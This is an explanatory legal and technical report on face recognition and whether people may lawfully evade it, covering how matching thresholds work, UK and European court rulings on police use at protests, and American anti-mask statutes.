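# Whether individuals may lawfully hide from machine perception

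## What does it mean to hide from a machine?

Face recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces to identify the person. Police use it to look for suspects, shops to spot known thieves, and border agencies to check travellers. It is one kind of machine perception, the use of sensors and software to work out who or what is present. Some people try to keep machines from identifying them by covering or painting their faces, altering the photographs they post, or taking another street. Whether the law allows this depends on where they are, what they do and what counts as allowing it.

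Hiding from a machine means preventing its operator from linking what the sensor records to an identity, regardless of who else sees the person. A barefaced stranger in a crowd of thousands is anonymous to nearly everyone around her, but a camera connected to a police database may identify her within seconds. If she paints a computer-generated pattern on her cheeks, she becomes conspicuous to people nearby, but the software may fail to detect her face.

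### From a face to a name

According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), facial recognition software has three parts. A detector finds the face in the picture, straightens it, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 pixels square, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A feature extractor, nowadays a neural network that developers train on labelled photographs of thousands or millions of people, converts the small picture into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face. A comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two templates u and v, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which gets closer to 1 as their directions get closer.

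Each developer picks its own scale for scoring how similar two faces are (the National Academies list one that runs to 19,000), and no standard ties the scores to probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the faces belong to one person. A low score can come from photographs of two strangers, or from a sharp passport photograph and a blurred snapshot of the same person. Much of the hiding described below works by deliberately lowering the score between images of the same person.

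A score alone doesn't settle whether two images match, so the operator picks a match threshold, and the system treats any pair that scores above it as a possible match. In an invented example, police put Ann, Ben and Carol on a watchlist, the set of people the system is looking for in a given deployment. Six people then walk past the camera, including Carol, who is looking down at her phone, and Dan, who is Ben's brother.

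| Passer-by | On the watchlist? | Best score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | 0.91 | Found | Found | Found |
| Ben | Yes | 0.74 | Missed | Found | Found |
| Dan | No | 0.66 | No alert | No alert | False alert |
| Carol | Yes | 0.58 | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Eve | No | 0.49 | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Fay | No | 0.31 | No alert | No alert | No alert |

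At a threshold of 0.80, the police find one of the three people they want and stop nobody else. At 0.55, they find all three but also stop Dan. Dan's score is higher than Carol's, so the operator must either miss Carol or stop Dan.

The same trade-off appears in real tests. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports several thousand searches against about 180,000 stored images. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found the right person in 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the database, and it returned no false candidates when the person was absent. At 0.80 it found 99.0%, but 2.7% of the searches for absent people produced a false candidate. At 0.70 the figures were 99.8% and 32.6%. Most of the photographs were good,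 and the software would do worse with a grainy frame from a street camera. At 0.80 the false-candidate rate was 0.04% for White people and 9.9% for Black women. Police chiefs responded by ordering a higher threshold, and forces then complained of too few leads, according to Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net*.

### Live and retrospective recognition

What happens after the score depends on when the search takes place. Live face recognition checks people against a watchlist as they walk past a camera. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how London's police do it. The software makes a template from each watchlist photograph and from every face that crosses a small patch of ground in front of the camera, then scores each passer-by's template against the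 list. A score above the threshold triggers an alert, and specially trained officers compare the two images and decide whether to approach. If there is no alert, the system deletes the passer-by's template immediately and blurs the face on the operator's screen. Police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the footage within 31 days.

False alerts are rare on this system. Of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science briefing office. These figures don't include wanted people the system missed. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) puts the chance of finding a listed person at 89%, so a listed person has roughly a one in nine chance of going undetected without trying to hide.

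Retrospective face recognition runs later, on stored photographs or video. Investigators take a picture from a street camera, a phone, a video doorbell or social media and search it against a database, which in Britain usually means photographs that police took of people on arrest. British forces run more than 25,000 of these searches on the national database every month. Criminal investigators often work without any threshold, as the National Academies explain. The software simply returns the most similar faces in order, whether or not the right person is among them, and a human reviewer has to reject all the wrong ones. (British police do apply a threshold to their national database, hence the quarrel over where to set it.)

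Human review is the last step in both kinds of search, and the Metropolitan Police say that a person always checks a retrospective match. The value of human review is debatable. The National Academies warn that reviewers may lack training or time, and that a high score can bias them before they start. In February 2024, a live system matched Shaun Thompson, a London community worker and one of the claimants in the High Court case, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted the match, yet they questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail after a wrong match, according to the Federation of American Scientists paper *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

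Live and retrospective searches pose different problems for someone who wants to hide. London's police announce their overt live deployments with signs and online notices, so she can cross the road to avoid them, and if she walks through without an alert, the system discards her template. Nobody announces a retrospective search, and a picture that a stranger takes today stays searchable for as long as somebody keeps it. The software also keeps improving. The National Academies report that one developer's error rates fell by about half each year from 2017, and that operators who update their software find matches in old files that they had previously missed. A face that is too blurred to identify this year may therefore be identifiable in three years.

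Covering the face does not stop systems that identify people by other means. Plate readers are cameras that automatically log vehicle number plates, which registration records link to each car's keeper. Gait analysis compares the way a person walks with recordings of known people. Phone networks and many apps log where a handset is, and the place where it spends each night usually points to its owner. Software can also follow a person without knowing who she is. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives the example of police searching hundreds of hours of street video for one style and colour of jacket.

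### The ways of hiding

Consider a peaceful marcher who carries a placard at a demonstration. She wears a scarf over her nose and mouth only so that cameras cannot identify her. She isn't cold or ill, her religion doesn't require it, and she has no offence to conceal. Her motive makes her case hard, because legislators wrote most mask laws with other people in mind.

The scarf is one of several things she might have tried. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, lists five points where a person can interfere: when someone collects images of her, when the software prepares them, when developers train the feature extractor, when an operator builds the database of known faces, and when the system matches a new picture. These are stages of the technology, but the law mostly concerns conduct, so it helps to sort the methods by what the person does.

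The marcher can stay out of view by taking a side street, leaving her phone at home, or asking friends not to post pictures of her. This denies the system the data it needs. It also demands more of her than any other method, since the surest way to avoid cameras at a demonstration is not to go. Fixed cameras make it harder still, and London's police plan to install facial recognition cameras across the West End by the end of 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*.

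**Covering the face.** Scarves, masks, sunglasses and hats either stop the detector from finding a face or hide too much of it for the extractor to produce a useful template. They also hide the face from people, which explains most of the legal trouble.

A person can hide from a machine by confusing its software. An adversarial pattern is a design on skin, clothing or an object, computed to make recognition software err. The wearer's friends may still recognise her face easily. Obfuscation, a related tactic, means adding misleading or confusing signals so that surveillance yields less information. For example, a hundred marchers might all wear the same printed face, or a phone might report false positions.

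**Altering images online.** Image cloaking slightly alters a photograph before its owner posts it, to spoil it for face recognition. It is aimed at companies that build databases from pictures on the web, such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion according to Wenger and colleagues. If the stored pictures of the marcher produce a misleading template of her face, an unaltered photograph of her at the demonstration should not match it.

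**Jamming or damaging equipment.** She could shine a laser into a camera lens, spray paint on it, or carry a transmitter that drowns out phone signals. These methods interfere with other people's property or with radio bands that other people are using, whereas the other methods change only her own route, appearance, pictures or signals. The law is by default much less tolerant of such interference.

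None of these is reliable against every system, and Wenger and colleagues expect the tools they survey to fail against an operator trying to identify a particular person. The methods also leave gaps between them. If the marcher takes off her scarf on the train home but keeps on the same yellow coat, an investigator with the station's video can use the coat to connect her face to the march.

### Three senses of "lawful"

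Someone who asks whether the marcher's scarf is lawful could mean three things. The marcher has a *freedom to hide* if no law forbids the act. A legislature can take this freedom away, typically with a mask law, which is any law that restricts covering the face in public, whatever its original purpose. She has a *protected right to hide* if a constitution or a human rights treaty stops the state from forbidding or punishing the act. She has a *claim not to be recognised* if others have a legal duty not to run recognition on her. If they comply, she has no need to hide. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld drew much the same distinctions in 1913, when he separated liberties, immunities and claims, all of which lawyers had been calling "rights".

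The marcher can have any one of the three without the other two. If a city has no statute on masks, no higher law protecting them, and no limit on whom police may scan, she is free to wear the scarf. But the council could ban it next week, and meanwhile the police may scan her eyes and forehead.

If she wore the scarf to a protest in a city with a mask law, in a country whose constitution protects masked protest, an officer might well arrest her under the statute. A court would eventually throw out the charge because she has a right to wear the scarf there, but she would still have no say over the scanning. She could be arrested even if, as some lawyers would argue, an unconstitutional ban was never valid law and she was free to wear the scarf all along.

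In a final city, the mask law is valid, so she has to leave her scarf at home and march with her face uncovered in front of a dozen cameras. But the city also forbids anyone to run face recognition on demonstrators, so nobody may lawfully use it to identify her.

Real places mix these. In early 2026, before further police powers over face coverings took effect that June, POST reported privacy campaigners' point that people in Britain may cover their faces where live recognition is running, unless a "section 60AA" order is in force, which lets officers make people remove disguises. That is a freedom to hide, with exceptions, but it came without a general claim not to be recognised. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that in April 2026 the court dismissed the challenge brought by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, a civil liberties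 campaigner, and found the policy compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The claimants plan to appeal. They had argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion, and had not asked the court to decide whether scanning crowds is proportionate. Data protection law still limits what police may do with a scan, but under the ruling they may keep making a template of every face that crosses the zone, including those of people who don't interest them.

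## How is face recognition used on protesters, and what have courts said?

Police can run live face recognition on people as they arrive at a demonstration, or search images of them afterwards. A marcher who is not on a watchlist has more reason to worry about the later search, because a live system like London's would discard her facial template.

The main rulings come from Britain and from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and they apply the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, Article 10 expression and Article 11 peaceful assembly. A government may limit these rights only if the limit has a basis in law that is public and clear enough to stop officials acting arbitrarily, which lawyers call the "quality of law". The limit must also be necessary in a democratic society, so courts ask whether the harm is proportionate to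 the gain. A police force with a clear policy can still use face recognition disproportionately, so a ruling on clarity does little to settle whether the use is proportionate.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, came within range of South Wales Police's cameras on a busy Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and while protesting outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer approached him. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed part of his appeal in August 2020.

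Holgate and Farbey, the judges in the later London case, recounted the High Court's ruling that police need no special Act of Parliament to scan a crowd, because their common law duty to prevent and detect crime covers it. Nobody disputed this on appeal. Police do need statutory powers for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or entering a home. The High Court also held that a scan, unlike an ordinary police photograph of someone in the street, interferes with private life because the software extracts a template, even if it deletes the template moments later. Bridges therefore had an Article 8 complaint although no officer had seen his match result.

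The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules did not make clear who could be put on a watchlist or set any criteria for where the cameras could go. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The rules left too much to individual officers, so the force's use of face recognition was not "in accordance with the law". The court also faulted the force's data protection assessment and its failure to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex.

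Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal thought the effect on him was negligible, and it refused to add up the negligible effects on everyone else who had walked past, because it saw proportionality as a matter of judgment, not multiplication. This is the most difficult part of the ruling for protesters, because much of the harm in scanning a march is that it deters people from attending, and a court that considers one passer-by at a time is unlikely to take that into account. Bridges's appeal did not raise freedom of assembly, so the judges did not rule on whether scanning a demonstration breaches it. They also left the police to write their own criteria and declined to rule on hypothetical future uses.

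### Glukhin v Russia

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in unauthorised protests. Glukhin was alone and disturbed nobody. Police found pictures and a video of the journey on the messaging service Telegram, identified him within days, and arrested him in the metro a week after the protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280) for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration using a "quickly assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

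The Russian government neither confirmed nor clearly denied that its police had used face recognition. Russian law did not require police to record a search or tell the person about it, so Glukhin could hardly prove that they had run one. The European Court of Human Rights still accepted in July 2023 that police had used the technology, first to identify him from online pictures and then, in real time, to find him on the metro. This matters for other protesters, who can seldom show how police identified them.

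The judges unanimously found breaches of Articles 8 and 10. They strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, but based their decision on necessity. The offence was minor, Glukhin had endangered nobody, and the police had used a highly intrusive tool against peaceful expression. The judges held that any police use of face recognition needs a high level of justification, and live use needs the highest.

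The judges did not forbid face recognition at protests, and accepted that police may need modern techniques against organised crime and terrorism. The ruling therefore gives firm protection to a peaceful person whom police pursue for a petty offence, but much less to a passer-by whose face is scanned while police look for somebody else. Russia had left the Convention system by the time of the judgment, so the ruling matters mostly to the remaining states.

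### Thompson and Carlo: the stop and the new policy

The London case began in February 2024, when the software mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother near London Bridge. The brother was on the watchlist for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. According to the claimants' account in Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, and officers repeatedly demanded fingerprint scans and inspected Thompson for scars and tattoos, although he had shown them several identity documents. Silkie Carlo, the group's director, witnessed the stop and became the second claimant.

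The High Court never ruled on whether that stop was lawful. Thompson and Carlo sued in May 2024, and the Metropolitan Police (the Met) asked to pause the case while it reviewed its policy, conceding that some passages could look more permissive than it intended. It published a new policy on 11 September 2024. Thompson then settled his complaint about the stop for a payment, and the claimants challenged the new policy instead.

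Under that policy, police may deploy live recognition only in one of three "use cases".

| Use case | When police may deploy | Where the cameras may stand | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hotspots | In an area about 300–500 m across where crime, or its growth, is in the top quarter for the police district, or where missing people are likely to be | In the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 m | Suspects in the kinds of crime typical of the area, suspected serious offenders, people wanted by the courts, some people under court orders; all missing people for a missing-person hotspot |
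| B: protective security | To guard critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a likely threat to public safety | Within about 300 m of the site, or near its transport links | People convicted of terrorism offences, suspects in crimes that threaten public safety, suspected serious offenders, people wanted by the courts, and some others |
| C: specific intelligence | When intelligence shows that a particular listed person is likely to be at a place | At that place | Suspected serious offenders, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, victims of serious crime |

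A senior officer must also judge each deployment proportionate. Big Brother Watch says the lawsuit led to changes in the watchlists, including the removal of broad categories for victims and people at "risk of harm". The removal is only partial, because use case C still covers victims of serious crime and vulnerable people.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, gave the court figures on 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. Police scanned about 1.7 million faces against watchlists averaging 15,537 people. The average deployment scanned about 13,000 faces and found 0.06% of the people on its watchlist. That is roughly nine people, or one for every 1,400 faces scanned.

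### Why the claim failed

The claimants argued that the policy left officers free to put cameras almost anywhere busy. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, first estimated that hotspots and their access routes covered 85% of London. After the police objected, he counted only roads and paths and got 62%. The police figure for places in hotspots where a camera could physically stand was 7.6%.

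The judges refused to admit Utley's evidence because they saw no inherent link between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness. The legal test was whether the scope of the power is "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it". A rule requiring cameras on every street at all times could pass that test, because it would leave officers nothing to decide, though it might well fail on proportionality. The judges' reasoning is sound on the point the claimants argued, but that point offers little to someone who wants to avoid being scanned.

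The judges found the policy clear enough for three reasons. First, police must base a hotspot's watchlist partly on the kinds of crime committed there, which ties the people sought to the place. Second, although the Met conceded that serious offenders and people wanted by the courts can go on a list anywhere in London, an officer must satisfy the rules on purpose, people and place all at once. Third, the duty to weigh proportionality limits every deployment. The judges also rejected a complaint that police could pick hotspots by "operational experience", reading the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge and not one officer's hunch. They noted that the claimants' barrister had not named any missing safeguard.

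The claimants did not argue proportionality or object in principle to live recognition at public events facing a threat, which left the strongest arguments for protesters out of the case. The judgment unsurprisingly does not cite *Glukhin*, because that ruling was decided on necessity. William Page, a legal scholar, writes on the blog Inforrm that the narrow claim also left other questions open, including racial discrimination, the reuse of one watchlist at several places, and permanent cameras such as those in Croydon, south London. The judges called the discrimination point "no more than faintly asserted" and declined to speculate about permanent cameras.

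According to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said the result confirmed that the Met was right to use the technology, and that the question was no longer whether to use it. The judges, however, had said they were not concerned with the technology's merits or demerits.

### The chilling effect in court

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful for fear of the consequences. Carlo gave her own experience as an example. She had been active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's coronation in 2023, but stayed away after the Met announced that it would use live recognition there. She avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which joined the case to assist the court, argued that police should need a stronger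 justification to use live recognition at protests.

The judges said the Commission's concerns might be important but were not the question before them, and they looked at what the policy requires of officers. An officer who authorises cameras must consider whether they might deter people from a lawful assembly, including when a march is due to pass through a crime hotspot. The more people a deployment affects, the harder it is to justify. The judges concluded that this guidance "recognises and deals with" the risk. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), they gave weight to the possibility that officers would refuse or modify a deployment.

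This is reassuring only as far as one trusts the officer, because the police decide whether the effect on a protest is acceptable and don't need prior approval from a judge or outside body. A court could still find a deployment disproportionate, but only after the march and only if someone brought a case.

The court also declined to admit Carlo's evidence that she had seen police stop people at deployments because their faces were covered. She said one officer accepted that passers-by may legally cover their faces but called it "suspicious activity" that entitled him to question them. The judges held that this evidence concerned how the policy operated in practice, which the claim did not challenge.

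On the day of the ruling, Thompson said he planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. He would need a court's permission. Even if he won, an appeal on the same grounds alone would leave proportionality undecided.

### The May 2026 march in London

Less than a month after the judgment, the Met used live face recognition at an anti-immigration march in central London. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) calls it the first use at a protest, which is right for London, but South Wales Police had scanned people outside the arms fair eight years earlier. The Met said it had intelligence that someone attending might threaten public safety. It put the cameras at approach points, not along the route. Reuters gave no figures for the march, and the six arrests it reported came from ordinary deployments in Victoria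 and Tottenham.

The police explanation fits either of two use cases. If the Met relied on specific intelligence about one person (use case C), it could use the cameras only to find that person. If it treated the march as an event under threat (use case B), it could check everyone against a much longer list, including people wanted by the courts for matters unrelated to the protest.

Keeping the cameras off the march route was a smaller concession than it sounds, because marchers could still pass them on the way there. To avoid them, a marcher would have had to work out from the Met's notices and signs which streets to take. People with outstanding warrants might well have turned back, and so might people who only wanted to keep their politics private from the police.

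Wrong matches are probably a small part of the problem. In the first eight months of 2024 the Met recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, which would mean about three in a crowd of 100,000. In the year to September 2025 the rate was closer to one in 300,000. Better accuracy would not address Big Brother Watch's objection to the May deployment, which was that people had to accept an identity check as a condition of attending. The Met argues in its policy that people may feel safer exercising their rights if police can spot someone dangerous. A credible threat to a march also threatens free assembly, and the case for cameras is strongest when police are looking for one named person.

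Cameras may scan future marches even if police make no special decision to use them, because the Met plans to put its permanent cameras in the West End, which large London marches often pass through. According to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), critics say the police are "rushing ahead" without regulation. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 Met officers were trying out handheld face scanners in November 2026. English police have also had wider powers over face coverings since June, so covering the face is a less dependable way to avoid recognition than it was. The government has promised a new legal framework for police face recognition, and Big Brother Watch says the government has also committed to a fivefold increase in the technology.

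### Hungary's ban on Pride

British police justify live face recognition by pointing to the people on their watchlists, whereas Hungary's parliament made attending some assemblies an offence. In March 2025 it banned assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to minors, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500) for taking part. It also extended police use of face recognition to all petty offences, so that officers could identify people who went to a banned march from pictures of the crowd.

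Police banned the Budapest Pride march that June. The city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event, and organisers estimated the crowd at well over 100,000. In July the police said they would take no action against participants, but in January 2026 prosecutors charged the mayor with organising a banned assembly.

The police fined none of the marchers, so nobody had a penalty to contest and the courts had no occasion that summer to rule on the use of face recognition against them. The government would have found *Glukhin* hard to overcome, because Hungary is a party to the Convention and a fine for peacefully attending a banned march is close to the fine in that case, for travelling with a cardboard figure of a man. The European Union's AI Act also bans most live face recognition by police, and its exceptions do not cover petty offences, although a government could answer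 that searching still pictures after the event is not live.

The size of the march and the mayor's backing protected the marchers that day. Identifying and fining 100,000 people would have been an enormous job for any police force. A smaller march in a town whose mayor supported the ban would have had neither protection.

### Police searches of protest pictures in the United States

American police have mostly used retrospective searches. During the 2015 Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, who was fatally injured in police custody, officers ran social media pictures through face recognition, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them in the crowd. That account comes from marketing material by Geofeedia, which sold social media monitoring to police and had reason to make the results sound impressive. The American Civil Liberties Union published the material in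 2016.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that six of them had used face recognition on images from the unrest and protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The agencies said they had searched only for people suspected of breaking the law. In August 2020, dozens of New York police officers surrounded the flat of Derrick Ingram, an activist they accused of shouting through a megaphone into an officer's ear. The police department confirmed that it had used face recognition in the investigation.

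In a later New York case, police wanted to identify a pro-Palestinian protester at Columbia University whom they accused of throwing an object at another demonstrator in 2024. The police department's own rules largely limited its face recognition searches to arrest photographs. A fire marshal, who worked for a different department, ran the protester's picture through Clearview AI, which builds its database from pictures on the web, and found a match among his school photographs. A judge dismissed the case in June 2025. Internal limits on police searches do little if an officer can ask a colleague in another agency to run the search.

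Few American courts have considered face recognition searches of protesters, and the US Supreme Court has not ruled on the technology. Police usually treat a match as a lead and then look for other evidence, such as a witness who picks out the suspect. The search may never appear in the case file, so the defendant may not know there is a search to challenge. The known cases are therefore a poor sample, since they involve people accused of assault or other crimes whose lawyers or local reporters discovered the search. A peaceful marcher who was identified but never charged would have no reason to suspect a search.

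## Which American laws punish covering the face?

Most American states have no law against covering the face at a march to keep police from searching for it afterward. *Anti-Mask Laws in the United States* (2025), from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), a group that defends the right to protest, counted 23 states and Washington DC with such laws in September 2025. Some of these laws make covering the face a crime by itself, while others punish it only if the person threatens someone or breaks another law. In Virginia it can be a felony, which can bring more than a year in prison. Most of the other laws make it a misdemeanor, a less serious class of crime.

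### From rent protests to campus protests

Massachusetts has punished people who disguise themselves to obstruct the law since 1809, but the best-known early mask law is New York's. Legislators passed it in 1845 after bands of disguised tenant farmers terrorised landlords in the Hudson Valley, and it stayed in force for 175 years. In *We Beat Back One Mask Ban in NY*, a commentary for the New York Civil Liberties Union, Chmielewski recalls that police used it to arrest anti-war protesters in the 1960s and Occupy Wall Street protesters in Guy Fawkes masks in 2011.

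Most of the other laws date from between 1920 and 1960, when legislators were responding to the Ku Klux Klan, whose hooded members attacked and terrorised Black people, Catholics and others. In testimony recorded in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), Hannah Meyers of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, credits these laws with greatly reducing the Klan's influence. For example, she says the Klan died out in North Dakota after a 1923 mask law. This is weak evidence, because the Klan collapsed nationwide later that decade. ICNL's *Anti-Mask Laws and the First Amendment* (2025) argues that many legislatures mainly wanted to signal moral disapproval and that police rarely enforced the laws.

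During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials urged people to wear masks, which was still a crime on paper under the old statutes. New York and Washington DC repealed their laws in 2020, and Georgia and Alabama suspended enforcement. Virginia's governor waived the state's ban by emergency order, but Dogwood, a Virginia news site, reported that the order would expire on 30 June 2021, after which violating the ban would again be a felony.

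The revival began with the protests over the war in Gaza. In June 2024 North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto to tighten the state's ban, and the bill's sponsor cited masked protesters on campuses. North Dakota extended its law in April 2025. New York, New Jersey and Washington DC passed narrower laws in 2024 and 2025. ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker*, which follows bills introduced since 2017, listed 44 on face coverings in April 2026, only six of which had become law. One of the six, in Arizona, would originally have made it a felony to wear any disguise at a protest, but the enacted version instead lets judges give masked offenders longer sentences.

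### Three kinds of mask law

ICNL sorts the laws into general bans, bans that depend on the wearer's intent, and added penalties for people who commit crimes in masks. Several states have more than one kind.

Eight states have a general ban on hiding one's identity in public: Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Minnesota, North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia and West Virginia. These laws list exceptions, typically for holiday costumes, theatre, protective gear at work and gas-mask drills, but none has an exception for protest. South Carolina's law carries up to a year in jail and has no exception for medical masks, so a cancer patient who wears one at a rally there risks arrest.

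Ten states punish wearing a mask with a particular intent connected to unlawful conduct. Tennessee's law, for example, applies only to people who intend to intimidate others out of exercising their civil rights. Prosecutors there charged a man who wore a gorilla mask while heckling Black Lives Matter demonstrators, but his lawyer successfully argued that he had not meant to intimidate anyone.

Ten states and Washington DC add a penalty when somebody commits a crime in a mask. How much this affects protesters depends on how serious the crime must be. Arizona's rule applies only to felonies. But in Ohio, three people who together commit even a minor misdemeanor in masks are guilty of a felony, and New Jersey's 2025 offence can apply to "disorderly conduct", a petty offence that can include a noisy but peaceful demonstration.

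### Is wanting to stay anonymous enough?

The marcher's case depends on whether a prosecutor must prove only that she meant to hide her identity, or must also prove a crime or an intent to intimidate.

A law that punishes covering the face only when the wearer intends to conceal her identity protects most people. Someone who covers her face against the cold, or to avoid infection, may hide her identity without meaning to. The intent requirement doesn't protect a marcher who wears a scarf only to hide her identity, and she would prove the intent herself by truthfully explaining why she wore it.

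**Georgia.** A person commits a misdemeanor if she covers any part of her face so as to conceal her identity, intends to conceal it, and is on a public way or public property. The marcher meets all three conditions. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 235* (2021) set the present wording, adding the intent requirement and an exception for people who mask on the advice of a health agency or health care provider. Counsel Stack's *Wearing mask, hood, or device which conceals identity of wearer* (2026), a copy of the statute on a legal research site, shows no later amendment. Georgia's Supreme Court narrowed the offence in *State v. Miller* (1990), ruling that the wearer must at least have reason to know that her mask makes others reasonably fear intimidation. The 2021 bill did not add this condition to the text, so an officer who knows only the statute would think he could arrest the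 marcher.

**Virginia.** The Code of Virginia's *Prohibition of wearing of masks in certain places; exceptions; penalty* applies to anyone over 16 who hides "a substantial portion of the face" in a public place with intent to conceal identity. A scarf over the nose and mouth would almost certainly qualify. The offence is a Class 6 felony, punishable by up to five years in prison. Outside a declared health emergency, a person who masks for medical reasons must carry a doctor's affidavit that describes the mask and gives the date she will no longer need it. The May 2026 amendment, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 1132*, concerned masked police officers and left the offence unchanged for marchers.

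North Carolina's law has no intent requirement. *Wearing of masks, hoods, etc., on public ways* covers anyone aged 16 or over who appears on a street in a mask, hood or device that disguises "the person, face or voice" so as to conceal identity. A companion section, *Wearing of masks, hoods, etc., on public property*, applies the same rule to public property and sets no minimum age. Since the 2024 changes, the health exception covers only medical or surgical-grade masks worn to prevent the spread of contagious disease, which the wearer must remove if a police officer or the property's owner or occupant asks. The marcher's scarf doesn't qualify. Another exception lets members of a society or organisation wear masks in a parade or ritual if they have a permit, so a fraternal order could march in hoods down a street where the marcher could not wear her scarf.

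**North Dakota.** ICNL classifies this law as intent-based, but since 2025 it has worked much like a general ban for people in groups. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1226* (2025) makes it a crime to cover any part of the face "with the intent to conceal the identity" while gathering in public with other people whose faces are partly covered. The penalty is up to a year in jail and a $3,000 fine. The only exception to the new rule is for Halloween, masquerades and similar celebrations. A marcher who wears a scarf to hide her identity therefore commits no offence if she is the only one with her face covered, but she does if a few others are wearing surgical masks because they have colds.

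A North Dakota House committee voted 12–0 to limit the new crime to people who stay masked "despite the request of law enforcement to unmask", which would have given them a chance to comply. A Senate committee removed that condition, and the Senate passed the bill 42–4.

She might argue that she wanted to hide only from software, not from people. The statutes don't specify from whom the wearer must intend to conceal her identity, although a failed 2017 Illinois bill would have required intent to hide from a peace officer. The argument would probably fail, because her scarf also hides her face from bystanders, and people run the software to find out who she is.

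### When the law also requires a crime or a threat

Florida's law broadly bans masks in streets, on public property and at demonstrations, but a later section limits the ban to people who act with one of four kinds of intent. Three concern denying other people their rights or equal protection, or intimidating, threatening, abusing or harassing them. The fourth is avoiding identification during conduct that "could reasonably lead to the institution of a civil or criminal proceeding". A peaceful march with a permit should not lead to any proceeding, so a masked marcher is safe. If the march spills onto a private car park, the law could apply to her, because the owner could sue her for trespass and the section covers civil cases too.

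New York's former law would have been a greater danger to her than its replacement. Governor Kathy Hochul first wanted a crime of masked harassment, which would cover people who mask to menace or threaten others. Some Democratic legislators worried about how police would enforce it and against whom, according to Gothamist's *Gov. Hochul, lawmakers strike deal on new crime of wearing mask*. The compromise, New York State Senate's *Evading arrest by concealment of identity* (2025), covers someone who hides her face "for no legitimate purpose" while committing or fleeing from a felony or a class A misdemeanor, with intent to avoid identification or arrest for that crime. It can add as many as 90 days in jail. Ordinary disorderly conduct is too minor to count, but resisting arrest is a class A misdemeanor, and police often add that charge when they break up demonstrations.

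California's law dates from 1873 and forbids wearing a mask to evade "discovery, recognition, or identification" while committing any public offence, or to escape after a charge, arrest or conviction. It doesn't apply to a person who is only protesting, as Jonathan Markovitz of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California told PolitiFact in 2025. The offence can be minor, but the person must be wearing the mask to get away with it. If a marcher put on a scarf at home to avoid cameras and later crossed a police line, a prosecutor would still have to show that she was wearing it to avoid being caught for crossing.

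The last column of the table below applies if she also commits a minor crime during the march, such as joining a sit-in on government property.

| State | What a prosecutor must prove besides a concealing mask in public | Penalty for the mask | Scarf on a peaceful, lawful march | Scarf plus a minor crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Intent to conceal identity and, since *Miller*, reason to know that others would fear intimidation | Misdemeanor | An offence on the text, but probably not under *Miller* | The same |
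| North Carolina | Nothing more | Misdemeanor | An offence | An offence, and a heavier sentence for the other crime |
| Virginia | Intent to conceal identity | Felony, up to five years | An offence | The same |
| North Dakota | Intent to conceal identity in a group where others have covered faces | Misdemeanor, up to a year | An offence if others are masked | An offence, even if she is the only one masked, if she wore the scarf to avoid identification for the crime |
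| Florida | Intent to intimidate or deny rights, or to avoid identification during conduct that could lead to a court case | The other crime also goes up one degree | No offence | An offence if she wore the scarf to avoid identification |
| New York | A felony or class A misdemeanor, no legitimate purpose, and intent to avoid identification for that crime | Misdemeanor, up to 90 days | No offence | Usually no offence, unless the crime is a class A misdemeanor |
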